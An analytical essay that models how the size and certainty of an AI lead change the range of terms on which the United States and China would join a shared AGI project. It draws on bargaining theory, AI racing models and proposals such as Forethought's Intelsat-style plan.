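# How the size of an AI lead changes the terms on which rivals would join a shared project

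## What are the two sides bargaining over, and when are terms acceptable to both?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, and more cheaply. States care who builds it first because the winner might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others. This gives states a reason to race, but also a reason to seek an alternative, since a state in a hurry may neglect safety and a state that comes second may lose nearly everything. One alternative is a *joint project*, a single AI development effort that both states fund, oversee and benefit from, in place of separate programmes.

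The *leader* is the state that is ahead in AI, currently the United States, and the *laggard* is the state behind it, currently China. The *capability gap*, or lead, is the distance between them, measured in months of progress. With a six-month lead, the laggard needs six months to reach the leader's current position. By joining a shared project, the leader gives up a race it may well win, while the laggard accepts a junior place in one its rival may dominate. Are there terms both would accept, and how do those terms change as the lead grows or becomes more certain?

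### What the terms contain

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more specific about terms than most proposals for a joint project. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote it for Forethought, a research group, and modelled the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be a coalition of democracies made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. MacAskill presumes that Washington would refuse China as a founder, so China could join later by buying shares. The plan is a good guide to what terms look like, but because rivals would not found the project together, it is not evidence that a leader and a laggard would sign them.

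The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that stay out of unauthorised frontier training and do not attack members. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies could buy shares but not vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as what values the AI must follow or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore make every ordinary decision alone and veto any major one. This is deliberate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over only a small number of decisions.

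China, with about a sixth of the world's population, could end up with at most about 24% by buying all of the 23% on sale and receiving a little under 1% from the reserve if nearly all countries qualify for it.

The bargain covers AI training, chips and trade as well as money and votes. Members promise not to train any AI model above a set amount of computation (10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations) without the project's approval, so joining means giving up their own programmes. In return, they receive profits in proportion to their investment and the right to buy the best chips. Non-members in good standing get cheap but restricted access to the models, trade in AI products and a promise that nobody will use the AI against their sovereignty. Other non-members lose all AI-related trade.

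The two sides also bargain over security, which in this plan means protection against both thieves and the leader. The United States might seize the data centres once the project had produced AGI. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that benefits both sides fails because one side will later be able to profit by breaking it. MacAskill proposes placing half the computing capacity outside the United States, giving every founder's leadership access to kill switches, and splitting the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among the founders, so that two-thirds of them must agree to unlock them. In the notes to a forum version, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches, and offers a weaker variant in which each founder can destroy only its own chips. He adds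 that he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all.

### When both would sign

A side's *outside option* is what it expects to get if the two sides fail to agree and both race. Its *minimum share* is the smallest share of control and benefits that it prefers to that outside option. The *zone of agreement* is the set of divisions that give each side at least its minimum share.

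The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *How to Find the ZOPA in Business Negotiations* illustrates the idea with a salary. A candidate will take no less than $70,000 and an employer will pay no more than $75,000, so any figure in that zone suits both. If the employer's limit is $65,000, no figure suits both, and they are right to walk away. The zone has a *width*, which is $5,000 in the first case, and a *position*, which determines whom it favours. If a better job offer raises the candidate's minimum to $73,000, the zone narrows to $2,000. If the candidate's minimum and the employer's limit both rise by $10,000, the zone stays the same width, but every salary in it is better for the candidate. "The leader is getting stronger" could therefore mean that the zone is narrowing, which threatens the deal, or that it is shifting in the leader's favour, which does not.

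Rivals can have a zone of terms acceptable to both, even when one side's gain looks like the other's loss, because a fight would destroy something they could share instead. This is the standard explanation, given by the political scientist Fearon (1995) in *Rationalist explanations for war*. In his example, two players can agree to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so each should refuse less than $30, and every split between $30/$70 and $70/$30 leaves neither worse off than a fight. The zone is $40 wide, which is the combined cost of the fight.

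More is at risk in an AI race. Let the *win probability* p be the chance that the leader wins if both race, so the laggard's chance is 1 − p. Let the *race disaster risk* d be the chance that racing ends in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing, beyond the risk under a joint project. This risk plays the same role as the $20 cost of fighting in Fearon's example. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) values the outcomes similarly. Keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth some multiple of that, and a catastrophe (loss of control over AI, destructive war, catastrophic misuse) is worth 0 to both.

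Now reduce the terms to one number. Let s be the leader's share of control and benefits, from 0 to 1, with 1 − s for the laggard. Write a for the leader's minimum share and b for the laggard's. Both accept the terms when

a ≤ s ≤ 1 − b.

The width of the zone is 1 − a − b. If a and b add up to more than 1, the width is negative and no division is acceptable to both sides. The zone's position is measured by its midpoint, which favours the leader when it is near 1. In Fearon's example, a and b are both 0.3, so the width is 0.4 and the midpoint is 0.5.

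MacAskill defends his 52% figure as a claim about a. Because the United States dominates AI and the most likely alternative to his project is American domination, he assumes that the United States would accept no less influence than 52%. The threats he lists that other countries could make are attempts to lower a by making going it alone worth less to Washington. The Netherlands could refuse to supply the machines that print advanced chips, and a group of democracies could start a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI".

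### What a single number hides

The share s leaves out three features of the bargain. First, control and benefits can be divided differently. In the Forethought plan, 52% of the equity is enough to make all the ordinary decisions. Second, a promised share may not be delivered, so an offer of 40% is worth less than that to a laggard if the leader will later be able to take everything. Third, the size of the prize can change, because a joint project might build AGI more slowly or more safely than a national one.

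These simplifications can make the zone of acceptable terms look too narrow or too wide. A single number makes it look too narrow because it leaves out trades across issues, in which each side gives up what it values less for what it values more. A laggard might care most about guarantees against attack, and a leader about keeping the data centres at home. The zone looks too wide if the thing at stake cannot be divided. Final command over a superhuman system may be indivisible, since a government either can give the last order or cannot. Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes explain many wars, since states can pay each other off or link one issue to another. But he granted that leaders often find such compromises impossible in practice, usually for domestic political reasons. Voting rules and split keys are meant to divide command, but nobody has tried them on anything like a superhuman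 system.

### From a lead to a win probability

A lead in months is not yet a chance of winning. The leader may have misjudged where the laggard stands, and much can happen before the finish: a breakthrough, a theft, a failed training run, a cut in the supply of chips. Suppose the best estimate of the lead is L months, and that errors and surprises together follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of σ months. The leader wins if its lead is still above zero at the end. The probability of that is

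p = Φ(L ÷ σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With no lead at all, p is 0.5. With a lead of six months, p depends heavily on σ:

| Standard deviation σ | Lead ÷ σ | Leader's chance, p | Laggard's chance, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 6 months | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
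| 24 months | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

This is an illustration, and the four standard deviations are not based on any measurement. A headline such as "six months ahead" is a poor guide to who will win, because the same lead makes winning close to certain in the top row and not much better than a coin toss in the bottom one. A leader that wanted a 95% chance of winning would need a lead of about 5 months if σ were 3, and about 20 months if σ were 12.

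The exact shape of the curve matters little. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also makes the odds depend on the lead divided by technological uncertainty, but for the case in which both sides hold back from racing, it uses a logistic curve, p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−L/σ</sup>), where σ is a scale factor rather than a standard deviation. When both curves have the same standard deviation, they agree to within about two percentage points on every row of the table.

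How much a lead raises the odds of winning depends on the technology as well as on what the two sides know. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) call a race more decisive when a small lead in performance gives a larger probability of victory, and they find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. In the formula, a decisive race has a small σ.

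The formula has two limits. First, it allows only a win for one side or the other. If a six-month lead at the finish is too short to yield a decisive strategic advantage, there is a third outcome in which nobody dominates, and p overstates what the leader stands to gain by racing. Second, it assumes that both sides use the same L and σ. If they agree on the odds but the outcome is far from certain, they have *shared uncertainty*. If each side rates its own chances higher than the other side does, they have *conflicting estimates*. For example, if the leader's analysts believe the second row of the table and the laggard's believe the fourth, the leader puts its chance of winning at 0.84 and the laggard puts its own at 0.40. These add up to 1.24, whereas consistent estimates would add up to 1.

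### The hypothesis, and Bostrom's early version of it

The hypothesis to test is that the two sides will reach a deal only if the leader is unsure of winning and the laggard is close behind. A leader who is sure of winning has little reason to share, and a laggard who is far behind has little to bargain with.

In the formula, the size of the lead and the uncertainty about the future affect p only through the ratio of the lead to σ. A 6-month lead with σ at 6 gives the same p as a 24-month lead with σ at 24, so a distant laggard facing a very uncertain future has the same odds of winning as a close laggard facing a fairly predictable one. If closeness matters in its own right, it must affect something other than the odds of winning. For instance, the disaster risk might depend on how tight the race is, or the laggard might have more to contribute when it is nearly level.

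The uncertainty half of the hypothesis goes back at least to Bostrom (2014), who argued in *Superintelligence* for starting collaboration as early as possible, while projects are still behind a "veil of ignorance". The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. In Bostrom's argument, the projects actually are in this position early on. Nobody knows which will reach superintelligence first, so each has a selfish reason to favour a collaboration that shares the benefits. Closer to the finish, the likely winner becomes clear, and it gets harder to persuade that project to share, even though its consent matters most.

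The formula gives the same result. If each remaining month of the race adds an independent surprise, σ grows with the square root of the time left, so a leader four years from the finish faces twice the σ of a leader one year away. If σ is 12 months with four years left and 6 months with one year left, a steady six-month lead is worth 0.69 at first and 0.84 three years later, because there is less time left for the leader to be overtaken.

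Uncertainty about who will win makes sharing attractive only to a party that values each extra share of the future less than the last. A state that valued every share equally would be indifferent between half the prize for certain and an even chance at all of it. Bostrom's argument relies on this kind of preference, which he thinks most people have. They would rather be certain of one galaxy's worth of resources than have a one-in-a-billion chance at a billion galaxies. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) later recast the arrangement as a kind of insurance, and Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) modelled it with two great powers. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about committees, that two factions that must both approve a project will do so only while it is unclear enough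 which of them will gain. The argument is weaker for parties that care about rank. Bostrom notes that no prize is large enough to satisfy several people who each want to be the richest, and great powers may well care about being first in the same way.

He also thought a worldwide collaboration would be hard to set up before governments take superintelligence seriously and before anyone can see how to reach it. Governments take it far more seriously now than in 2014, but they have presumably also learned something about who is ahead from the developments that changed their minds.

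The project Bostrom had in mind would distribute its benefits to all of humanity. If the leader's share is fixed in advance, a rising p must at some point make racing the better bet for the leader. If the share is negotiable, a more confident leader can ask for 80% when it would once have settled for 60%, and the laggard may agree because its own prospects have worsened. Bostrom's argument shows only that generous terms become harder to agree on as the likely winner becomes clearer, not that all terms do.

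## Does a larger lead shrink the range of acceptable terms or only move it?

In the simplest case, a larger lead only moves the zone of agreement. Suppose that both sides agree on p, can divide control and benefits in any proportion, and value each extra share as much as the last. Let the whole prize under a joint project be worth 1, and let the winner of a race take all of it unless the race ends in catastrophe.

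The leader expects p(1 − d) from racing, so it accepts any share s for which

s ≥ p(1 − d).

The laggard expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Its share of the joint project is 1 − s, so it accepts when 1 − s ≥ (1 − p)(1 − d), which rearranges to

s ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The width of the zone is the upper limit minus the lower one:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) − p(1 − d) = 1 − (1 − d) = d.

The win probability has dropped out. The two outside options always add up to 1 − d, however the odds divide that sum between the two sides, and a joint project is worth 1, so there is always d left to bargain over. With d at 0.2, the zone looks like this:

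| Win probability p | Leader's minimum share | Most the laggard will let the leader have | Width | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.792 | 0.992 | 0.20 | 0.892 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The range of acceptable terms stays equally wide as the lead grows, but the laggard's share shrinks. If d is 0.2, the laggard gets between 40% and 60% at even odds, and between 0.8% and 20.8% at p = 0.99. With the same d, MacAskill's assumption that the United States would take no less than 52% fits a leader that puts its chances at 0.65.

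The last row is odd because the leader would give up as much as a fifth of the prize for the agreement of a laggard that has no chance of winning. The leader would do so because one race in five ends in catastrophe, but this makes sense only if the laggard can still make the race dangerous.

### The same range with a different cost

The derivation has the same structure as Fearon's general model, in which state A wins a war with probability p and fighting costs the two states c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. Both states prefer a deal to a fight if A's share is between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>, so the width of this range is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub> whatever p is. In the AI version, the leader's cost is pd and the laggard's is (1 − p)d, which add up to d.

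The two versions differ when one side is far ahead because Fearon's costs are fixed amounts. Suppose A would win with probability 0.9 and a war would cost each side 0.2. The range would run from 0.7 to 1.1, but A cannot hold more than everything, so it stops at 1 and its width is 0.3 instead of 0.4. A weak state whose chance of winning is worth less than the cost of fighting would concede everything, but it cannot concede more. Disaster risk has no such effect, because a side with a small chance of winning also has little to lose from a catastrophe. A very large lead therefore narrows the range slightly, to the extent that a race takes money and effort as well as creating risk.

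Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar result for a different kind of deal, in which two countries pause their most advanced AI work and continue their safety research. Each country's gain from the deal is the fall in catastrophe risk, multiplied by the value of what it would hold if it survived, plus the development costs it saves. In Gan's illustrative example, each country gains 1.5 if a race would leave them with equal control. If the leader would take 90% of control, the same formula gives the leader 1.98 and the laggard 1.02, which still adds up to 3.0.

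But in Gan's deal each country keeps the share of control it would have had in a race, so nothing compensates the laggard for its smaller gain. The laggard must pay for monitoring out of that gain, and a smaller gain also makes cheating more tempting. With an even split of control, the two countries can sustain the pause until month 18.9. If the leader would win 55% of the control in a race, they can sustain it only until month 10.8, and at 60%, only until month 2.9. An uneven race can therefore ruin a deal whose total value is unchanged, if the terms cannot be adjusted to suit the weaker side.

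Risk aversion would widen the range of acceptable terms, conflicting estimates could eliminate it, and the laggard may put little value on a promise that the leader can later break. Without those complications, and if terms can be adjusted freely, a larger lead changes the width of the range only if it also changes d.

### Why a close race might be more dangerous

A state with a rival close behind has little time for precautions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at any given level of capability. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) raises the possibility that a rival near the frontier adds almost as much danger as the leader does, because there are then two dangerous programmes. In Gan's scenario, a rival racing six months behind adds little danger, raising the chance of catastrophe from 75% with the leader's programme alone to 80%.

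*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of corner-cutting. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 0.3 probability of disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

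Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the top team is ahead by Δ. The top team will choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety level to just below Δ/e − Δ, and its AI would then work with about that probability. If the second team stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability Δ/e, which is worth (1 − e)Δ/e to the second team. The two amounts are equal, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. It would gain if the leader chose any higher safety level.

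The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ/e. In this model, a larger lead lets the leader take more safety precautions without falling behind, so the chance of disaster falls linearly as the lead (Δ) grows and reaches zero when the lead equals the enmity (e).

Setting e = 1 matches the assumption that the loser of a race gets nothing. The leader always wins, so racing is worth Δ to the leader and nothing to the laggard, and the zone of agreement for the leader's share runs from Δ to 1. With a lead of 0.25, the leader would accept as little as a quarter of the prize, because it would have to race so recklessly to win. With a lead of 0.9 it would insist on at least nine-tenths, and with a lead of 1 the zone shrinks to a single point.

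This depends on both teams knowing who is ahead. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose the same level of safety, so the actual gap cannot affect the risk. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is also safer on average. With two teams, e = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one-half if neither team knows either capability, compared with two-thirds if both teams know both.

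### A zone that narrows as the lead grows

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader is certain to win, whatever the size of the lead. Suppose instead that the leader's chance of winning, p, can vary, and that the danger, d, varies with it as d = 0.4(1 − p). At even odds d is 0.2, as before, and it falls to zero as the leader becomes certain to win.

| Win probability p | Disaster risk d | Leader's minimum share | Most the laggard will let the leader have | Width |
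|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.616 | 0.736 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.864 | 0.904 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Now a larger lead both moves the range of acceptable terms and narrows it, mostly because the leader demands a larger share. At p = 0.9, the leader's minimum share is 0.864, compared with 0.72 when d stays at 0.2, since the leader has less reason to give up share for safety. The laggard's position hardly differs between the two cases.

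If cooperation itself caused no losses, some division of the prize would suit both sides until p, the leader's chance of winning, reached 1. But a joint project brings inspections, slower decisions and leaked secrets. If these use up a fraction k of the prize, the range of acceptable terms has width d − k. With k = 0.05 and d fixed at 0.2, the width is 0.15 at every p. If instead d = 0.4(1 − p), the range closes at p = 0.875. That is a lead of about seven months if the lead has a standard deviation of six months. So if close races are more dangerous, modest losses from cooperation are enough to rule out a deal well before the leader is certain of winning.

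### Whether leaders spend their lead on safety

A larger lead reduces the danger only if the leader uses it to be careful. In Gan's simulations, the laggard starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops, because at first 81% of the laggard's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The leader can therefore pause alone for 12 months without being overtaken. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is 29%, against 80% in an all-out race. If both countries pause for 12 months, the chance is 27%, only slightly lower than when the leader pauses alone.

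Cooperation helps because two countries can pause for longer than the lead allows. A 24-month pause by both, used here as a stand-in for a joint project, brings the risk down to 7%. The prize survives with probability 0.93 under the project and 0.71 if the leader pauses alone, so d is 1 − 0.71/0.93, or about 0.24. If ideas spread to the laggard at half the speed, the leader can pause alone for 15.2 months, three months longer than before, and the risk is 18%. Against the same 7%, d is then about 0.12, so the zone is half as wide.

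These figures come from a scenario whose main inputs are judgements, including the 75% risk from the leader's own programme. They also depend on the assumption that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's programme. If the laggard's programme continues anyway, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even when both countries pause for 24 months.

A leader may also prefer not to use its lead to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, and suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China. In the model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has exceeded a steadily rising safety threshold, not on the gap between the firms. If both race, the risk is the same whether the second firm is level or far behind, and the lead changes the risk only if it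 affects the leader's decision to slow down.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows to a safe pace until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing. It gets 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races. Slowing down gives the leader a higher payoff than racing if the rival will also slow down once it has caught up. Fudenberg and Koh also find that the leader would be less willing to wait for a follower that slowed down. A wider gap can therefore make the leader less careful, which is the opposite of the assumption in d = 0.4(1 − p).

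### When the laggard is the reckless one

The laggard's behaviour also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge of a dangerous technology in steps, at random times. At each stage, a state can wait or deploy what it has. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race, but a state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy safely.

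If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits unless it catches up, so the race is more dangerous when the two are level. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it risks deploying early. Catching up then reduces the danger, because a laggard can compete only at the limit of what it understands, while a state that has caught up can deploy something equally powerful that it understands better. In one numerical example, the early attempt has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and the same capability deployed with more knowledge has a 1% chance.

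*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports experimental evidence that competitors develop AI less safely when they fall behind. But Stafford and colleagues point out that overall risk is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that it has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners.

Between bitter rivals, d could rise and then fall as the gap grows. Suppose it is 0.10 at even odds, 0.25 at p = 0.75 and 0.05 at p = 0.95. The zone of acceptable terms would then widen from 0.45–0.55 to 0.56–0.81, before narrowing to 0.90–0.95. These values of d are invented, but they show that a growing lead need not shrink the zone at every step.

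### Does a leader far ahead still have a poor outside option?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build artificial superintelligence is a bad choice under the same assumptions that motivate it. Artificial superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state has reason to race for it only if the first to build it gains a decisive strategic advantage, and if states know this and put their own survival first. But under those assumptions, a rival about to lose has reason to attack. A technology strong enough to overpower every army would also destroy the state that built it if it escaped control, and the few people who commanded it could overpower their own country's institutions.

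*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. The paper also describes the race as dangerous in three ways, including loss of control.

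These payoffs are the same for both states, so they don't show how a leader far ahead would value its options. A lone racer's payoff of 2 out of 10 implies that d is 0.8 even without a competitor. On that assumption, a leader with p = 0.95 would accept as little as 19% of a joint project. If d were 0.02, it would insist on at least 93%. Whether the leader's outside option is poor therefore depends on which of the dangers remain when the laggard is far behind.

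Loss of control is the danger most likely to shrink as the lead grows, because a rival that is far behind puts less pressure on the leader. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage could come only from very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control, and that competition makes this worse. But d counts only the risk beyond that of a joint project, which would face the same technical problem unless its members agreed to go more slowly. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a leader is unlikely to pull away gradually, because its rivals would notice and intervene, or the technology would spread to them. If so, a comfortable lead may not last long enough to be of use.

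The concentration of power does not go away when the lead grows, but it makes victory worth less to the leader without destroying the prize. Suppose the leader values winning alone at 0.9 because of the damage to its own institutions, and a joint project would avoid that damage. At p = 0.9 and d = 0.04, the smallest share it would accept falls from 0.864 to about 0.78, and the zone of acceptable terms widens from 0.04 to about 0.13. But the officials who decide whether to race may be the ones who would gain the power, and they may not count it as a loss.

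Unlike the danger from haste, the danger of war could grow with the lead. Katzke and Futerman allow three ways to race without a serious risk of war: the rival does not understand what is at stake, the leader deceives it about its progress, or the rival thinks it has a good enough chance of winning. A leader far ahead cannot count on the third. Suppose that the danger from haste is 0.4(1 − p), as before, and that the danger of war adds 0.4(p − 0.5), which is zero at even odds and 0.2 when the leader is sure to win. The total is 0.2 at every p because the risk of war rises exactly as much as the risk from haste falls, so a larger lead again moves the zone without shrinking it.

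The numbers were chosen to cancel, but they illustrate how large the threat of war would have to be. The laggard would need to see the leader's progress in time, be able to destroy enough data centres or chip plants to matter, and be willing to risk nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman think the laggard might judge that a limited cyber or conventional attack would not escalate.

An attack that stayed limited would set the leader back without ruining both sides, so it would lower p and leave d unchanged. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 0.95, and there is a 30% chance that an attack makes the race even. The leader's overall chance falls to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.82. With d at 0.2, its minimum share drops from 0.76 to about 0.65. The laggard can then ask for more, but the zone of acceptable terms is no wider.

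## How far ahead can a state be and still accept an equal share?

An equal share is the simplest division to propose, and the leader is the side more likely to refuse it. In the linear baseline, where each extra share is worth as much as the last, the leader refuses once p(1 − d) is above one-half. With d at 0.2, the threshold is p = 0.625, or a lead of only about four months if the standard deviation σ is 12 months. A leader that dislikes gambling would still accept half at a larger lead, and how much larger depends on how much more it values winning everything than having half.

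### When half is nearly as good as everything

Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's paper on early agreements, assumes little difference between the rivals. In his example, two great powers each hold 10 units of resources today. If they race, one gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. If they make a deal, they divide the 10,000 between them. He assumes no risk of disaster. He also assumes that both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Economists call this *log utility*, because the value of a holding is its logarithm.

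On this scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and a single unit is worth 0. At even odds the race is therefore worth 2, the same as 100 units. Each power would prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to racing, and an equal split gives it 5,000. The calculation depends only on the ratio between the winner's holding and the loser's, not on the 10 units that each holds today.

The same steps give the zone of agreement at any odds. Racing is worth 4p to the leader. A share s of the prize is worth 4 + log<sub>10</sub> s, so the leader accepts when

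s ≥ 10,000<sup>p − 1</sup>.

The laggard's minimum share is 10,000<sup>−p</sup> by the same reasoning, and the width of the zone is 1 − 10,000<sup>p − 1</sup> − 10,000<sup>−p</sup>.

| Win probability p | Leader's minimum share | Laggard's minimum share | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.0006 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.0003 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.0002 | 0.37 |
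| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |

These widths match the gains from a deal that Moorhouse calculates as a percentage of the prize. They come entirely from the dislike of risk, since the linear baseline has no zone when d is zero. The two powers are in effect insuring each other, and insurance is worth most when the outcome is least certain. As p rises, the leader has less to insure against, and its minimum share rises slowly at first and then very fast. The laggard's minimum is tiny throughout, so nearly all the narrowing comes from the rise in the leader's minimum.

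Some division is acceptable to both powers until the leader is almost certain to win. An equal split is acceptable to both only while 10,000<sup>p − 1</sup> is no more than one-half, so p can be at most 0.925. By symmetry, the lower limit is 0.075. Moorhouse rounds these limits to 0.92 and 0.08. A state could be a 12-to-1 favourite and still prefer half the prize to the race. That is a lead of about 17 months if σ is 12 months, or a little under 9 months if σ is 6 months.

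The limit depends on the size of the prize. For a prize of N units it is 1 − log 2 ÷ log N, so with 100 units in place of 10,000 it falls to about 0.85. The zone is narrower too, with a width of 0.80 at even odds and 0.35 at p = 0.9. A larger prize makes the leader readier to share equally because half of the prize grows along with the whole, and losing becomes worse by comparison. (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches the opposite result, that a smaller advantage for the winner favours cooperation.)

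Letting the loser keep 100 units while the prize stays at 10,000 has exactly the same effect as shrinking the prize to 100. A state that expected to keep its sovereignty and its nuclear deterrent after losing would have less reason to accept an equal share as insurance. The 0.92 figure therefore assumes that losing the race leaves a state close to ruined.

### Does it pay to wait for news?

Two sides that could sign a deal today could also wait until it is clearer who will win. Moorhouse argues that waiting reduces the expected gain from a deal, even when one side is already well ahead.

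His argument starts from the fact that today's p must equal the average of the values that p might take tomorrow. If both sides expected the news to favour the leader, they would already have raised p. The width of the zone is also concave in p, so it falls faster and faster as p moves away from even odds. (Its second derivative, −16(ln 10)<sup>2</sup>(10,000<sup>p − 1</sup> + 10,000<sup>−p</sup>), is negative everywhere.) A step away from even odds therefore narrows the zone more than an equal step back would widen it.

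Suppose p is 0.8 and news is equally likely to move it to 0.7 or 0.9. The zone's width is 0.84 today. It will rise to 0.94 if the laggard gains ground (p = 0.7) and fall to 0.60 if the leader does (p = 0.9), for an average of 0.77. A laggard that waits and gets good news will therefore find a wider zone than today's, but neither side can count on that. In the linear baseline with a fixed d, news would not change the width.

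The leader still has a motive to wait for the news before signing. If the two sides always divide the gain from a deal evenly, the leader gets 58% of the prize by signing at p = 0.8. If it waits, it gets 53% or 70%, an average of 61%, and the laggard loses what the leader gains. Moorhouse answers that the laggard can offer the leader better terms for signing early, and that these can come out of the surplus that waiting would destroy.

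That overstates the loss from a short wait. If the two sides still reach a deal after the news, they still have the whole 10,000 units to divide, and they lose only certainty about the terms. With log utility, the leader's prospect of 53% or 70% is worth a guaranteed 60.9% to it, and the laggard's prospect of 47% or 30% is worth a guaranteed 37.6%. These add up to 98.5%, so an immediate deal that gave the leader 61% or 62% would be better for both than waiting, but only 1.5% of the prize is at stake. They lose much more if waiting goes on until the race is decided, or if talks are more likely to fail when the zone is narrow.

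Moorhouse's conclusion also holds only if the terms can change. When an equal share is the only offer, a leader at p = 0.95 turns it down. If the next piece of news will move p to either 0.90 or 1, there is an even chance that the leader will later accept the same offer.

### A treaty that offers only equal terms

Onni Aarne and James Petrie analyse an offer of that kind in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They have in mind a treaty that AI chips themselves would help to verify or enforce, and that would preserve the present balance of power. With the treaty worth 1 and defeat or catastrophe worth 0, a state that values winning at U(W) prefers the treaty when

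U(W) × (1 − d) × p < 1.

The paper's example sets U(W) at 1.5 and d at 10%, so a state stays in as long as its chance of winning is below 0.74. Both inputs are judgements. A state that valued territory and resources linearly would put U(W) between 2 and 10, depending on how much it would hold under the treaty, while a state content with what it has would put it near 1. The estimate of d starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The paper raises this figure because the survey allowed for the possibility of states coordinating, and because respondents probably did not count lesser catastrophes such as a great-power war. The limit falls to 0.70 if d is 5% and U(W) stays at 1.5, and to 0.56 if U(W) is 2 and d stays at 10%.

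Aarne and Petrie also give a level of risk above which the treaty is stable whatever the odds, but they misstate it as 1/U(W). Setting p to 1 in their own condition gives

d > 1 − 1/U(W).

When the value of winning, U(W), is 1.5, the correct figure is 33%, not 67%. The two formulas agree when U(W) is 2, but the misstated one is too lenient at higher values. If U(W) is 4 and d is 30%, the treaty would count as stable at any odds under the misstated formula, although a state would in fact leave if its chance of winning were above 36%. The error does not affect the 0.74 figure.

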